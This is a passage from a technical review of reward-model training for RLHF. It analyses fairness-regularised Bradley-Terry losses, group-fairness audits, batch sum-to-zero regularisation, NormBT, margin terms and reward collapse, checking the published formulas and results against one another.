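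They then varied the settings, using Llama 3. FR beat plain DPO for all five values of τ they tried, from −5 to 10, with length-controlled win rates between 19.72 and 20.48. Win rates without length control varied more, from 14.44 at τ = −5 to 17.35 at τ = 2. Results on both benchmarks first improved and then declined as α rose from 0 to 0.15, and also as γ rose from 0 to 1.5. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the decline to fairness coming at the expense of usefulness, and the robustness to τ to the three properties that all members of the family share.

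These results support using the losses to train policies, but they are weak evidence about score levels. A policy's probabilities add up to one for each prompt, so DPO cannot raise the implicit scores of all responses to a prompt together, as an offset would. Neither benchmark measures harmlessness specifically, so the prediction that uneven scores make a policy neglect it remains untested.

### Even margins and uneven levels

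Ouyang and colleagues do not report the calculations that follow, which use only their formulas and published averages.

Both losses depend only on score margins, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt or category changes neither loss. In the earlier example of the recipe and the lock, the margins are 1 and 2, and Jain's index is 0.9 whether the two prompts' levels are equal or 4 points apart. The helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF have mean margins of 0.87 and 1.08, which give an index of 0.99. This measure therefore rates the two categories as almost perfectly fair, even though their levels differ by 2.9 points.

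The loss applies Jain's index to individual pairs, whose margins vary far more than the category means do. If the margins follow a bell curve, an accuracy of 73.8% implies that their standard deviation is about 1.6 times their mean, which puts the index near 0.29. The difference between the helpful and harmless means accounts for less than 1% of the variance in margins, so the fairness term acts almost entirely on differences between pairs in the same category.

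Many of the differences between margins are appropriate, because some choices are close and others are obvious. A margin represents a predicted preference, so equal margins would mean the model predicts that people are equally sure about every comparison. Bai and colleagues found that the margins of an ordinary reward model matched crowdworkers' choices well, and training strongly towards equal margins would make that match worse.

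The network's shared weights may explain why the curves for helpful and harmless data moved closer together. Suppose a feature that detects dangerous content has a weight of −3, and its value averages 0.1 in the helpful data and 1.0 in the harmless data. The feature then lowers the average harmless score by 2.7 points relative to the helpful one. If it also makes margins in the harmless data vary a lot, the fairness term might halve its weight to even them out, which would shrink the gap from this feature to 1.35 points. This is a side effect, and halving the weight of a feature that had offset part of the gap would widen it instead.

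The gap between categories may also be due to chance. In the plots, the HH-RLHF scores range from roughly −12 to 2 for the Bradley-Terry model, −2 to 10 for FR and −10 to 2 for FC. The FR scores are about ten points higher than the Bradley-Terry scores, although none of the losses explains a difference in overall level. If the overall level can shift this much between training runs, the gap between two categories may shift by a few points too. Ouyang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and no other group appears to have replicated the result.

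The plots should also come with a numerical measure of the gap between stereotypical and other sentences, because the same absolute gap would look smaller in a wider distribution. On CrowS-Pairs, the Bradley-Terry scores span about 2.5 points, the FR scores about 4 and the FC scores about 5. Dividing the gap by the spread within each category, over several runs with different random starting weights, would show whether FR and FC reliably narrow it. A useful comparison would be to subtract category means from the Bradley-Terry scores, which makes the category averages equal without changing how responses to the same prompt are ranked.

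### Difficulties with the losses as printed

The table below applies the two losses to two preference pairs, with τ = −1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

| Margins | Jain's index | Bradley-Terry loss | FR loss | FC loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.113 | 0.443 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.338 | 0.178 | 0.427 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.181 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| −1 and −1 | 1.0 | 1.313 | 1.113 | 1.857 |

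The first two rows have the same average margin. The FR loss is lower for the equal margins, as intended, but the FC loss is lower for the *unequal* ones. This happens because the Bradley-Terry loss is positive, so multiplying it by a larger fairness value increases the product, which training minimises. Dividing by *F*<sup>γ</sup> would reverse this and give 0.222 for the equal margins against 0.267 for the unequal ones. The software may do something similar. Ouyang and colleagues link to their code, and anyone who wants to reuse FC should check the code against the formula first. If the code does follow the formula, then FR and FC push margins in opposite directions and still produce similar plots and similar gains over DPO, so evenness of margins cannot be the common cause.

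In the third row, raising one margin from 1 to 3 improves one pair and harms none, yet it lowers Jain's index from 1.0 to 0.8. *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) criticises the index for the same problem in resource allocation, its original setting, because the allocation with the best index may leave someone worse off without benefiting anyone else. With two pairs, the FR loss still falls from 0.113 to 0.021, because the gain in usefulness outweighs the loss of evenness.

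At τ = −1, the fairness measure is *n* times Jain's index, where *n* is the number of pairs. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) proves that, for independent draws from one distribution, the index approaches a constant as *n* grows. The measure therefore grows in proportion to *n*, while the Bradley-Terry loss does not, because it is an average. In a batch of 256 pairs, the FR loss is −25.3 if every margin is 1. If half of the margins rise to 3, the loss rises to −20.3, so training would work against the improvement. The strength of the regularisation therefore depends on how many pairs the software includes each time it computes the measure. Ouyang and colleagues trained on eight processors. For the same α, computing the measure separately on each processor's 32 pairs would make the term about eight times weaker than computing it over the whole batch. For FC, the batch size only multiplies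 the whole loss by a constant, which matters less.

Lastly, the fairness measure is defined only for non-negative amounts, but margins can be negative. With an accuracy near 74%, about a quarter of the HH-RLHF margins are. At τ = −1 the formula still returns a number, but it no longer measures what it should. In the last row of the table, both pairs are in the wrong order by the same amount, and Jain's index is a perfect 1. At τ = 0.5 the formula takes the square root of each pair's share of the total, which has no real value when the share is negative. At the start of DPO, the policy is normally identical to the model it started from, so every implicit margin is zero and the fraction is 0/0. Training at τ = 0.5 evidently worked, so the software must handle these cases in some way the formulas omit, such as clipping or an absolute value, and this could affect the results.

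### A rejected answer that deserves a higher score

The complaint behind this view is that a rejected answer to one prompt can outscore a chosen answer to another, though the rejected answer may be better. Ouyang and colleagues accept this objection in an appendix. Suppose four responses to one prompt score *y*<sub>1</sub> > *y*<sub>2</sub> > *y*<sub>3</sub> > *y*<sub>4</sub>, and the dataset pairs *y*<sub>1</sub> with *y*<sub>2</sub> and *y*<sub>3</sub> with *y*<sub>4</sub>. Then *y*<sub>2</sub> is rejected and *y*<sub>3</sub> is chosen, but *y*<sub>2</sub> should still score higher. Ouyang and colleagues instead ask for fairness between whole distributions from different domains, where, they write, absolute reward values are "generally incomparable".

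This means accepting much of the within-prompt view. If scores from different domains are not comparable, a lower level for harmless data is not an error about quality, and equal levels would be no more accurate. The remaining argument for correction is practical and concerns later steps, and it is a good argument for filtering. A developer who keeps every reply scoring above −3 would keep the average helpful reply in HH-RLHF, chosen or rejected, and discard the average chosen reply from the harmless part. The filtered data would contain little about refusing harmful requests, whatever the reason for the gap.

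If scores *are* comparable to some degree, the same objection applies to whole categories. Workers steered the two kinds of conversation in HH-RLHF so differently that some of the 2.9-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and equalising the levels would then remove information. Ouyang and colleagues give no independent measure of the quality of the two parts, so readers can't tell from the size of the gap how much of it is bias.

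### Equal scores for social groups

Other researchers apply fairness to reward models in the more usual sense, as equal treatment of groups of people. The same ambiguity appears there, because a method can compare groups by their scores or by their margins. (*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, despite its title, concerns neither. Its reward model scores how fair a piece of reasoning is, for instance about granting bail.)

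In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) call a reward model fair if it gives every group the same average score for responses of equal quality, even when the groups ask different questions. They compared eight occupations, including physicists, economists and computer scientists. For each occupation, they took 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. They used "write an abstract for a paper with this title" as the prompt and scored the real abstract as the response. They assumed the abstracts were equally good because experts wrote all of them.

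All eight reward models tested, including several leaders on RewardBench, had statistically significant differences between groups, and in each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of groups differed. With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences reach significance. When the reported test statistics are converted into shares of variance, the author's field explains about 3% to 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. This is a real effect, but it may partly reflect differences in style or length between fields, and it does not yet show what users of a trained policy would notice.

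Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer, but their support for this claim is much weaker. Their measure divides the largest difference between two groups by the model's mean score. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry model is arbitrary, and moving it changes the result. If group averages run from 1 to 2 around a mean of 1.5, the measure is 67%, and adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9%. One model's value is −112% because its mean score is negative. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the RewardBench leader at the time, looks fair by this measure, at 12%. By share of variance, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every score, it is the second most uneven of the eight models, at about 16%.

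They found that five of the other seven models ranked the fields much as Nemotron did, with correlations of at least 0.82 between group averages. Levels left over from random starting weights would not agree this closely, so the levels more likely come from learned features or similar training data. However, three of the five models come from one research group, which makes the agreement weaker evidence, and the other two of the seven correlated negatively with Nemotron.

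A loss that acts on levels has to use the scores themselves. *Idea: Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models* proposes minimising the mutual information between scores and sensitive categories, which measures how much a score reveals about the category of the text. It is zero only if every category has the same score distribution, so a gap in level raises the loss even when all margins are equal. This comes much closer than FR or FC to the aim that Ouyang and colleagues state, but it requires a list of categories, which they hoped to avoid. The method uses adversarial training, and the reported results are near-neutral scores on CrowS-Pairs and a second stereotype test, smaller disparities on HH-RLHF after reinforcement learning, and improvements across 19 categories of harm in another safety dataset. It shares the weakness of any demand for identical distributions,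 which is that if one category really contains worse responses, the loss still pushes the model to give it the same score distribution as the others.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) works with margins instead. Its method, FARO, attaches a demographic attribute to each preference pair and adds a constraint to Bradley-Terry training. In the simplest version, the average predicted probability of the preferred response must be nearly the same for every group. A second version applies this condition separately to correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs, and a third applies it separately within each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age in an educational setting. During training, the penalty for each constraint grows as long as the model violates it.

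The constraint compares group averages, so margins can still differ between pairs in the same group. This avoids FR's conflict with calibration. But the predicted probability depends only on the margin, so FARO does not correct level gaps. If every pair in HH-RLHF had its category's mean margin, the predicted preferences would be 70% for helpful data and 75% for harmless data. The model would then satisfy a constraint with a tolerance of five percentage points, despite its level gap of 2.9.

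For their main tests, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset that records raters' demographics, and evaluated them on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether stereotypes influence a model's answers. On questions with too little information to answer, the bias score fell from 14.7 for the original Gemma 2 model to 6.8 with the first constraint, while accuracy stayed within a point. For two other small models, the score fell by about 20 to 30% with the better constraint for each. Some of the improvement could come from the preference data, because the comparison is with the original language model rather than a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints. Choi and colleagues also prove that, up to a small slack, a policy trained on a FARO reward violates the fairness condition no more than one trained on an ordinary reward. The BBQ test does not check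 this result, because it uses the reward model to choose among answers and does not train a policy with it.

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audit reward models over nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity. They examine separately how well a model agrees with each group's choices and whether it favours responses associated with some groups. They find significant discrepancies between groups and propose a method for reducing them. Agreement with a group's choices depends on the margins between scores, so adjusting score levels cannot improve it.

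Sometimes the unfairness comes from disagreement between groups, because one reward model can't fit opposite preferences about the same pair. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) shows in a controlled setting without label noise that averaging preferences lets the majority dominate. Learning the different preference patterns separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best and worst served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. *APPA* (2026) deals with the conflict later, when a server combines rewards from several groups to train one policy. A fairness index compares the groups' rewards for each question. While the index is low, the server gives more weight to the groups the policy serves badly, and once it is high enough, the server returns to a plain average. The index reached at least 0.999 in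 one set of experiments. Unlike FR and FC, it compares the groups' rewards directly, so a group whose reward model had a lower zero point would look badly served and receive extra weight.

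## The view that the loss gives scores the wrong spread

In the Bradley-Terry model, the margin between two responses' scores represents how strongly people prefer one to the other. Some researchers argue that the Bradley-Terry loss often produces margins of the wrong size, either because scores keep spreading apart throughout training or because every prompt ends up with the same spread. Shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount would not fix this, because the margins would stay the same.

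### Why margins keep growing

Suppose 100 people compare the same two recipes and 73 prefer the first. The average loss over their 100 labels is lowest at a margin of log(73/27), or 0.99. A larger margin would lower the loss on the 73 labels but raise it by more on the other 27. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no vote against the chosen response and the best margin is infinite. Even at a margin of 10, where the loss is only 0.00005, a larger margin would reduce it further.

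So a network that already ranks every training pair correctly can lower its loss just by doubling all its scores. A margin of 1 becomes 2, and the predicted preference rises from 73% to 88%, with no change in the ranking and no new information about the recipes.

The growth slows because the loss flattens. If a model stored one adjustable number per response, its margins would eventually grow like the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of that time would add about 0.7. After long training, the spread depends on when the developers stopped, how large their update steps were and whether they penalised large weights, as well as on how strongly people preferred the chosen responses.

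Two things limit the size of margins in practice. Training usually makes only one pass over the data, so the network can't memorise a pair's label before it is trained on that pair. The network also ranks some new pairs wrongly, and large margins on those pairs greatly increase the loss. If a network ranks 75% of new pairs correctly and gives all pairs margins of the same size, the loss is lowest when that size is log 3, or about 1.1. This is consistent with the result of Bai and colleagues, whose reward models had margins that matched crowdworkers' choices well. Unbounded margins should matter more when developers make several passes or use labels that a network can fit almost perfectly, such as labels from another model.

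Label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers, gives margins a finite target. The loss is computed as if each label had a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 10%, for example, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and rises beyond it.

### Hidden states that move apart

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the growth of scores to the network's hidden states. Leaving out the constant, the score is the product of the output weights *w* and the final hidden state *h*, which they split into three factors:

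$$r(x,y) = \lVert w \rVert \cdot \lVert h(x,y) \rVert \cdot \cos\psi$$

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and ψ is the angle between *w* and *h*. The margin has the same form, with the difference between the two hidden states in place of *h*:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \lVert w \rVert \cdot \lVert h_c - h_r \rVert \cdot \cos\psi_\Delta$$

In four runs for each model, the length of *w* started near 1 and was still near 1 after training. A margin can therefore grow only if the difference between the hidden states gets longer or points more directly along *w*. For example, a difference of length 4 with a cosine of 0.25 gives a margin of 1. The network can raise the margin to 3 by turning the difference until the cosine is 0.75, or by stretching it to a length of 12. Stretching lowers the loss on a correctly ranked pair without improving the ranking.

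In two models of about 3 billion parameters each, the average length of the difference grew throughout training. The length also varied more and more between pairs, with a long tail of very large values. Hong and colleagues hypothesize that uneven growth in the length of hidden states causes overfitting, so that a reward model keeps improving on familiar data while it ranks unfamiliar responses poorly. They base this on earlier research that linked large outputs in ordinary classifiers to over-confidence.

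### A penalty on the batch average

Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BT} + \lambda\,\bar r^{\,2}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big(r(x_i,y_{i,c}) + r(x_i,y_{i,r})\big)$$

Here |*B*| is the number of pairs in the batch (128 in their experiments), *r̄* is the average of all the scores in it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues argue that BSR restrains extreme scores, and support this with a gradient that pulls each response's score towards zero in proportion to that score.

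The printed gradient doesn't match the formula for the penalty. The derivative of *r̄*² with respect to any one score is 2*r̄*/|*B*|, which is the same for every response in the batch. If the batch average is zero, the penalty's gradient is zero for every score, however extreme. A batch with scores of +10 and −10 has a penalty of zero, while a batch with scores of 3 and 2 has one of 6.25 before multiplication by λ. The printed gradient is that of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which would be 100 for the first batch and 6.5 for the second.

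As defined, BSR acts on score levels. Averaged over random batches, the penalty equals the square of the overall mean score plus 1/128 of the variance in level between pairs, so it fixes the zero point of the scores and very slightly discourages differences in level between prompts. It does not directly limit margins, because adding 5 to a chosen score and subtracting 5 from the rejected one does not change the batch average.

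BSR could still affect the hidden states indirectly. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two hidden states in a pair, so a component they share can drift during training and make all the hidden states longer. If that component points along *w*, the drift also shifts the average score, and BSR will limit it. The measured lengths of hidden states varied less with BSR and stayed in a similar range on familiar and unfamiliar data. The results below are for whichever of the two penalties the published code computes.

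### Unseen prompts and unseen response models

To test for overfitting, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, using two of the four responses to each prompt. They discarded GPT-4's grades and took the labels from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that served as the reference scorer. They then compared the trained models with ArmoRM on four test sets:

- the unused pair of responses to each training prompt
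- new prompts, with responses from the same 17 language models as in training
- the training prompts, with responses from four new language models
- new prompts, with responses from the four new models.

They measured accuracy on the first set and Kendall's tau on the other three, which have four responses per prompt. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one.

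With the plain Bradley-Terry loss and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Kendall's tau was 0.705 on new prompts answered by familiar models and 0.587 when the new models answered the same prompts. These values correspond to ordering 85% and 79% of pairs correctly. New prompts alone did not lower accuracy, which was also 85% on the unused responses to training prompts.

| Reward model | New prompts: plain loss | New prompts: with BSR | New prompts and response models: plain loss | New prompts and response models: with BSR |
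| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.616 | 0.620 | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

BSR improves both 3B models by about 0.02, or roughly one more correctly ordered pair in a hundred. But it hardly narrows the gap between familiar and new response models, which falls from 0.118 to 0.110 for Qwen2.5 3B and stays at 0.07 for Llama 3.2 3B. So BSR seems to make the reward model slightly better in general, rather than specifically more robust to new kinds of response.

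Overfitting may not explain all of the gap. The 17 original models range from GPT-4 to a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023, so their answers often differ greatly in quality. The four new models are all instruction-tuned and have at most about 7 billion parameters, and their answers may be harder to rank. Testing a second, independent scorer on the same sets would show how much harder the new answers are to rank.

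Hong and colleagues also tried three other losses, two of which limit the margin directly. A hinge loss drops to zero once the margin reaches a set value. On new response models, it did better than the plain loss with both Llama models and worse with both Qwen models. A normalised loss divides the margin by the square root of the sum of the two squared scores, which caps the margin at √2 and the predicted preference at about 80%. It came last in all sixteen tests (four models on four test sets). If large margins were the main cause of poor rankings, these two losses should have done much better. Hong and colleagues conclude that the length of the hidden state carries useful information and should be constrained only lightly.

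The third alternative pushes scores further apart by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, one that pushes chosen scores above zero and one that pushes rejected scores below it. It did worse than the plain loss in all sixteen tests, as Hong and colleagues had predicted from their hypothesis. But the choice of terms may also explain the result. They are the same as Sun and colleagues' won-or-lost classifier, which did worse than the Bradley-Terry loss when few labels were wrong. ArmoRM scores a given answer the same way every time, so its labels have none of the noise of human raters, and one would expect the classifier terms to do badly with them.

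### Harder comparisons and reinforcement learning

Hong and colleagues then used BSR to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a curated dataset of 80,000 pairs. They tested the model on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and varies their style. A comparison is hard when the wrong response has the more elaborate style and easy when the correct one does.

| Strength of BSR (λ) | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
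| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

At the strongest setting, BSR raises accuracy on hard comparisons by 7.9 points, lowers it on easy ones by 6.5 and leaves overall accuracy unchanged. A reward model that gave less weight to style would show this pattern. The exchange can be a good one, because hard accuracy correlated best with the quality of the policy trained afterwards, while easy accuracy had a correlation near zero, according to RM-Bench results that Hong and colleagues cite. The first row shows a published model that another group trained, so differences in training could also matter. But the model with the weakest penalty has almost the same results, which suggests that the trend down the table comes from BSR.

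They also estimated the effective rank of the hidden states, meaning how many independent directions they occupy. For the plain model, it rose from 23 on the training data to 34 on RM-Bench, while with BSR it stayed at about 33.5. They interpreted the rise as a sign that the plain model had overfitted its training data.

Hong and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with RLOO, which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. They sampled two responses per prompt, so the training signal was the difference between the two scores, and any offset shared by both cancelled. Any benefit from BSR in these experiments must therefore come from better score differences within prompts, not from the score levels that its formula controls.

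In the first experiment, a small Qwen2.5 policy was trained with the 3B reward models. The policy's scores from ArmoRM stopped rising in the second half of training with the plain reward model but kept rising with the BSR model. The second experiment used the 8B reward models, with λ set to 0.001, and evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate was 2.59% for the starting policy, 8.41% after training with the plain reward model and 9.02% after training with the BSR model.

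The 7% gain that Hong and colleagues report in their abstract is relative. The win rate rose from 8.41% to 9.02%, a gain of 0.6 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about one point, so this result could easily be chance. The effect on length is much clearer, as responses were 39% shorter with the BSR model than with the plain one. This fits the RM-Bench evidence that BSR reduces the weight of style.

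An independent test found no benefit from BSR on ordinary comparisons. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that averaged 72.23 on RewardBench with BSR and 72.25 without it. They did not test BSR on RM-Bench, where Hong and colleagues had found the trade-off between hard and easy comparisons.

### Compressing high scores after training

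Another option is to leave the loss alone and reshape the scores before using them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the observation that Bradley-Terry scores do not reflect diminishing returns. Once a response is clearly good, a still higher score should be worth little. The proposed transformation subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt and then takes the logarithm of the logistic function:

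$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{ref})\big)$$

*u* is the logarithm of the predicted probability that the response beats the reference. If the reference scores 1, responses with scores of 0, 2, 6 and 11 get values of −1.31, −0.31, −0.007 and −0.00005. Raising the score from 0 to 2 increases *u* by 1, while raising it from 6 to 11 increases *u* by less than 0.01. A policy trained on these values therefore gains almost nothing from raising an already high score.

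Because the reference answers the same prompt, subtracting its score cancels the prompt offset. The transformation keeps the order of responses within a prompt, so it has no effect on best-of-n. It compresses only scores above the reference. A response 10 points below the reference gets a value of about −10, so very low scores stay as spread out as they were. The compression also depends on the scale of the trained scores, so if a reward model's margins are inflated, its scores will reach the flat part of the curve too early.

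### Pairs that look different get larger updates

Hong and colleagues look at how far scores have spread by the end of training. Xie and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, look at which preference pairs do most to shape the scores. In the output layer, the size of the update from one pair is exactly

$$\big(1-\sigma(r_c - r_r)\big)\cdot\lVert h_c - h_r\rVert$$

where *r<sub>c</sub>* and *r<sub>r</sub>* are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The first factor is the prediction error, which is 0.5 for a tie and shrinks towards zero as the model ranks the pair correctly by a wider margin. The other factor is the distance between the two hidden states, and it can be large whether or not the model has ranked the pair correctly.

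In a safety pair, one response might refuse a request while the other complies. The texts have little in common, so their hidden states might be 10 apart, and the model might already rank them correctly with a margin of 2. The size of the update is then 0.12 × 10 = 1.2. Two computer programs that differ in one character might have hidden states only 1 apart, and the model might rank them in the wrong order, with a margin of −0.5. The size of that update is 0.62 × 1 = 0.62. So the pair that the model ranks correctly changes the output weights about twice as much as the pair it ranks incorrectly.

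For the rest of the network, the product gives only an upper limit on the updates, up to a constant and under an assumption about how smoothly the network behaves. Xie and colleagues therefore measured the updates directly. Among pairs with nearly equal margins, the updates grew steadily with distance. On RewardBench, the Reasoning section had the smallest distances and the smallest updates.

The correction, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by *μ*/‖*h<sub>c</sub>* − *h<sub>r</sub>*‖, where *μ* is a running average of the distance over recent batches. A pair at half the average distance counts double, and a pair at twice the average counts half. The software treats this weight as a constant when it computes the update, because otherwise the network could lower its loss just by moving hidden states apart.

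NormBT evens out the size of the updates to the output layer, but not their effect on margins. If two tied pairs have distances of 10 and 1, an ordinary update to the output layer moves the first pair's margin 100 times as far as the second's. NormBT reduces this ratio to 10. It also leaves margins unbounded, since the weighted loss still falls as they grow, and it does not address score levels.

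Xie and colleagues trained two small models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets and tested them on RewardBench:

| Starting model and training data | Average: plain loss | Average: NormBT | Reasoning: plain loss | Reasoning: NormBT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 74.70 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
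| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

(Xie and colleagues print 75.24 for the second plain-loss average, but the four section scores average 74.70.)

Most of the improvement is in Reasoning, as the analysis predicts. Cases where the model trained with NormBT was right and the other model was wrong were most common among pairs with small distances. One such pair is two programs for finding the largest prime factor of a number. They differ only in that the faulty one tests whether the number itself, rather than the candidate factor, is prime. Five repeated runs on half of the Unified-Feedback pairs gave an average gain of 5.2 points in Reasoning (standard error 2.1) and 1.5 points overall (standard error 0.6). Repeated runs are rare in this literature, and these make the result more credible than most.

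NormBT also improved overall scores on three harder benchmarks, by 1.1 points on RM-Bench, 4.1 on RewardBench 2 and 0.5 on PPE. In best-of-n sampling with up to 402 responses per prompt, the responses it selected scored higher under a larger reference reward model. That reference model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which was also the source of the NormBT training pairs, so any quirks of the dataset would affect both models. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

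It is less clear whether NormBT would help on ordinary human data. A small distance between two responses can mean that one has a subtle but decisive fault, or that they are about equally good and the label is close to random. NormBT gives both kinds of pair more weight. The first kind is common in code and mathematics, but the second may be more common in HH-RLHF, where people often disagreed about which reply was better. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or near-duplicate pairs would need careful handling.

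### Using the strength of a preference

Raters' reports of how strong their preference is could tell the loss how large a margin should be. The Llama 2 variant of the loss, from 2023, uses them in this way:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

where *m* is larger for stronger preferences. With *m* = 1, a score margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, and the model needs a margin of 2 to bring the loss down to 0.31. Training therefore pushes the responses in strongly preferred pairs further apart. A later variant multiplies the loss for each pair by *m*, so that strong preferences count for more. Neither version sets an upper limit on margins.

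Xie and colleagues tested both on Unified-Feedback, using the difference between the two responses' ratings as *m*. Subtracting *m* lowered the RewardBench average by 1.0 point for Gemma and 0.6 for Llama. Multiplying by *m* raised it by 0.3 and 0.1, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to noise in the ratings. Units may be another problem, because ratings have their own scale while margins are log-odds. If a rating difference of 3 is subtracted, the model needs a margin equivalent to a 95% preference just to get the same loss as a tie would without the subtraction.

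Label smoothing, which gives margins a finite target, did worse in the same tests, lowering the average by 2.3 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama. When Xie and colleagues combined it with NormBT, the Gemma average rose from 69.95 to 73.46, almost the same as with NormBT alone. They argue that smoothing weakens all updates, including the small ones from pairs with similar responses, and that NormBT restores those small updates.

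RewardBench measures accuracy, so it is a poor test of whether margin terms and smoothing achieve their aim of giving margins the right size. A margin term could make score differences match people's strength of preference much better without improving accuracy. Comparing predicted and actual preferences on held-out pairs, as Bai and colleagues did, would test that aim directly.

### Whether every prompt should have the same spread

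A reward model may also fail to distinguish between prompts that call for different spreads. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, Song, Cai and colleagues report that late in training the scores follow the same distribution for very different prompts. They call this reward collapse and consider it a fault because prompts differ in the range of answers they allow. Poems can range from poor to excellent, whereas answers to an arithmetic question are mostly right or wrong.

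A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose raters have ranked three responses to a prompt, the network can set each score separately, and all scores must lie between 0 and 1. The ranking gives three pairs. Raising the top score and lowering the bottom one increases the margins and reduces the loss, so these scores go to 1 and 0. If the middle score is *b*, the part of the loss that depends on it is

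$$-\log\sigma(1-b) - \log\sigma(b)$$

The total loss is lowest when the two margins are equal, at *b* = 0.5. The scores that minimize the loss are therefore 1, 0.5 and 0 for every prompt, because nothing in the calculation depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for 17 × 23 and the responses are a clear correct answer, a slightly clumsy correct answer and a wrong one, scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 would make more sense. But their total loss is 1.30, compared with 1.26 for the evenly spaced scores.

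With four ranked responses and scores limited to between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the scores no longer distinguish the best response from the second best, although the raters did. If scores may range from 0 to 10, the best values are about 10, 6.7, 3.3 and 0. Over a short range the loss is nearly a straight line, so it is lowest when the better half and the worse half are as far apart as possible. Over a longer range the loss curves, and equal spacing makes it lowest. The spacing therefore depends on the permitted range and the number of responses, not on how good the responses are.

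Song, Cai and colleagues propose using this dependence by training with differently shaped losses for different kinds of prompt, so that each kind can have its own distribution of scores. Their experiments suggest that this considerably reduces collapse. However, the developer has to decide which shape suits which prompt, which adds to the loss a human judgement about the prompt that was not in the raters' rankings.

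The calculation describes the end point of training for a network that can fit every ranking independently. Real networks use the same weights for all prompts, and a single pass through the data usually ends well before that point. Reward collapse is therefore a more serious concern with small datasets and repeated passes than in typical training. Bai and colleagues could not have measured calibrated margins if the scores had collapsed completely.

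Reward collapse also shows a difficulty with making score distributions similar everywhere. In a dataset with two responses per prompt, complete collapse would give every pair the same margin, which is perfectly fair by the fairness term of Ouyang and colleagues. They ask for similar distributions across kinds of data, not across single prompts. This is compatible with giving open-ended and factual prompts different distributions if each kind of data has a similar mix of the two. But if one kind is arithmetic and another is poetry, making their distributions alike would remove a difference that should exist.

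The loss can produce different spreads if the labels show how much people agree. If ten people judge each pair, they might split 9 to 1 over two answers to an arithmetic question and 6 to 4 over two poems. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with no margin term or regularisation, is then lowest at a margin of 2.2 for the arithmetic and 0.4 for the poems. Ten labels per pair cost ten times as much as one, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to train on a tenth as many pairs.

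## The view that comparable scores need absolute judgements

Ten labels for every pair would teach a reward model how far apart two recipes should score, but not whether recipes should score higher than answers about locks, because same-prompt comparisons leave the prompt offset free. Some researchers conclude that developers need absolute judgements, which concern one response at a time, and that no change to the loss can replace them. Examples are a rating out of five, a grade such as "good" or "bad", or a sign from a real user that an answer helped.

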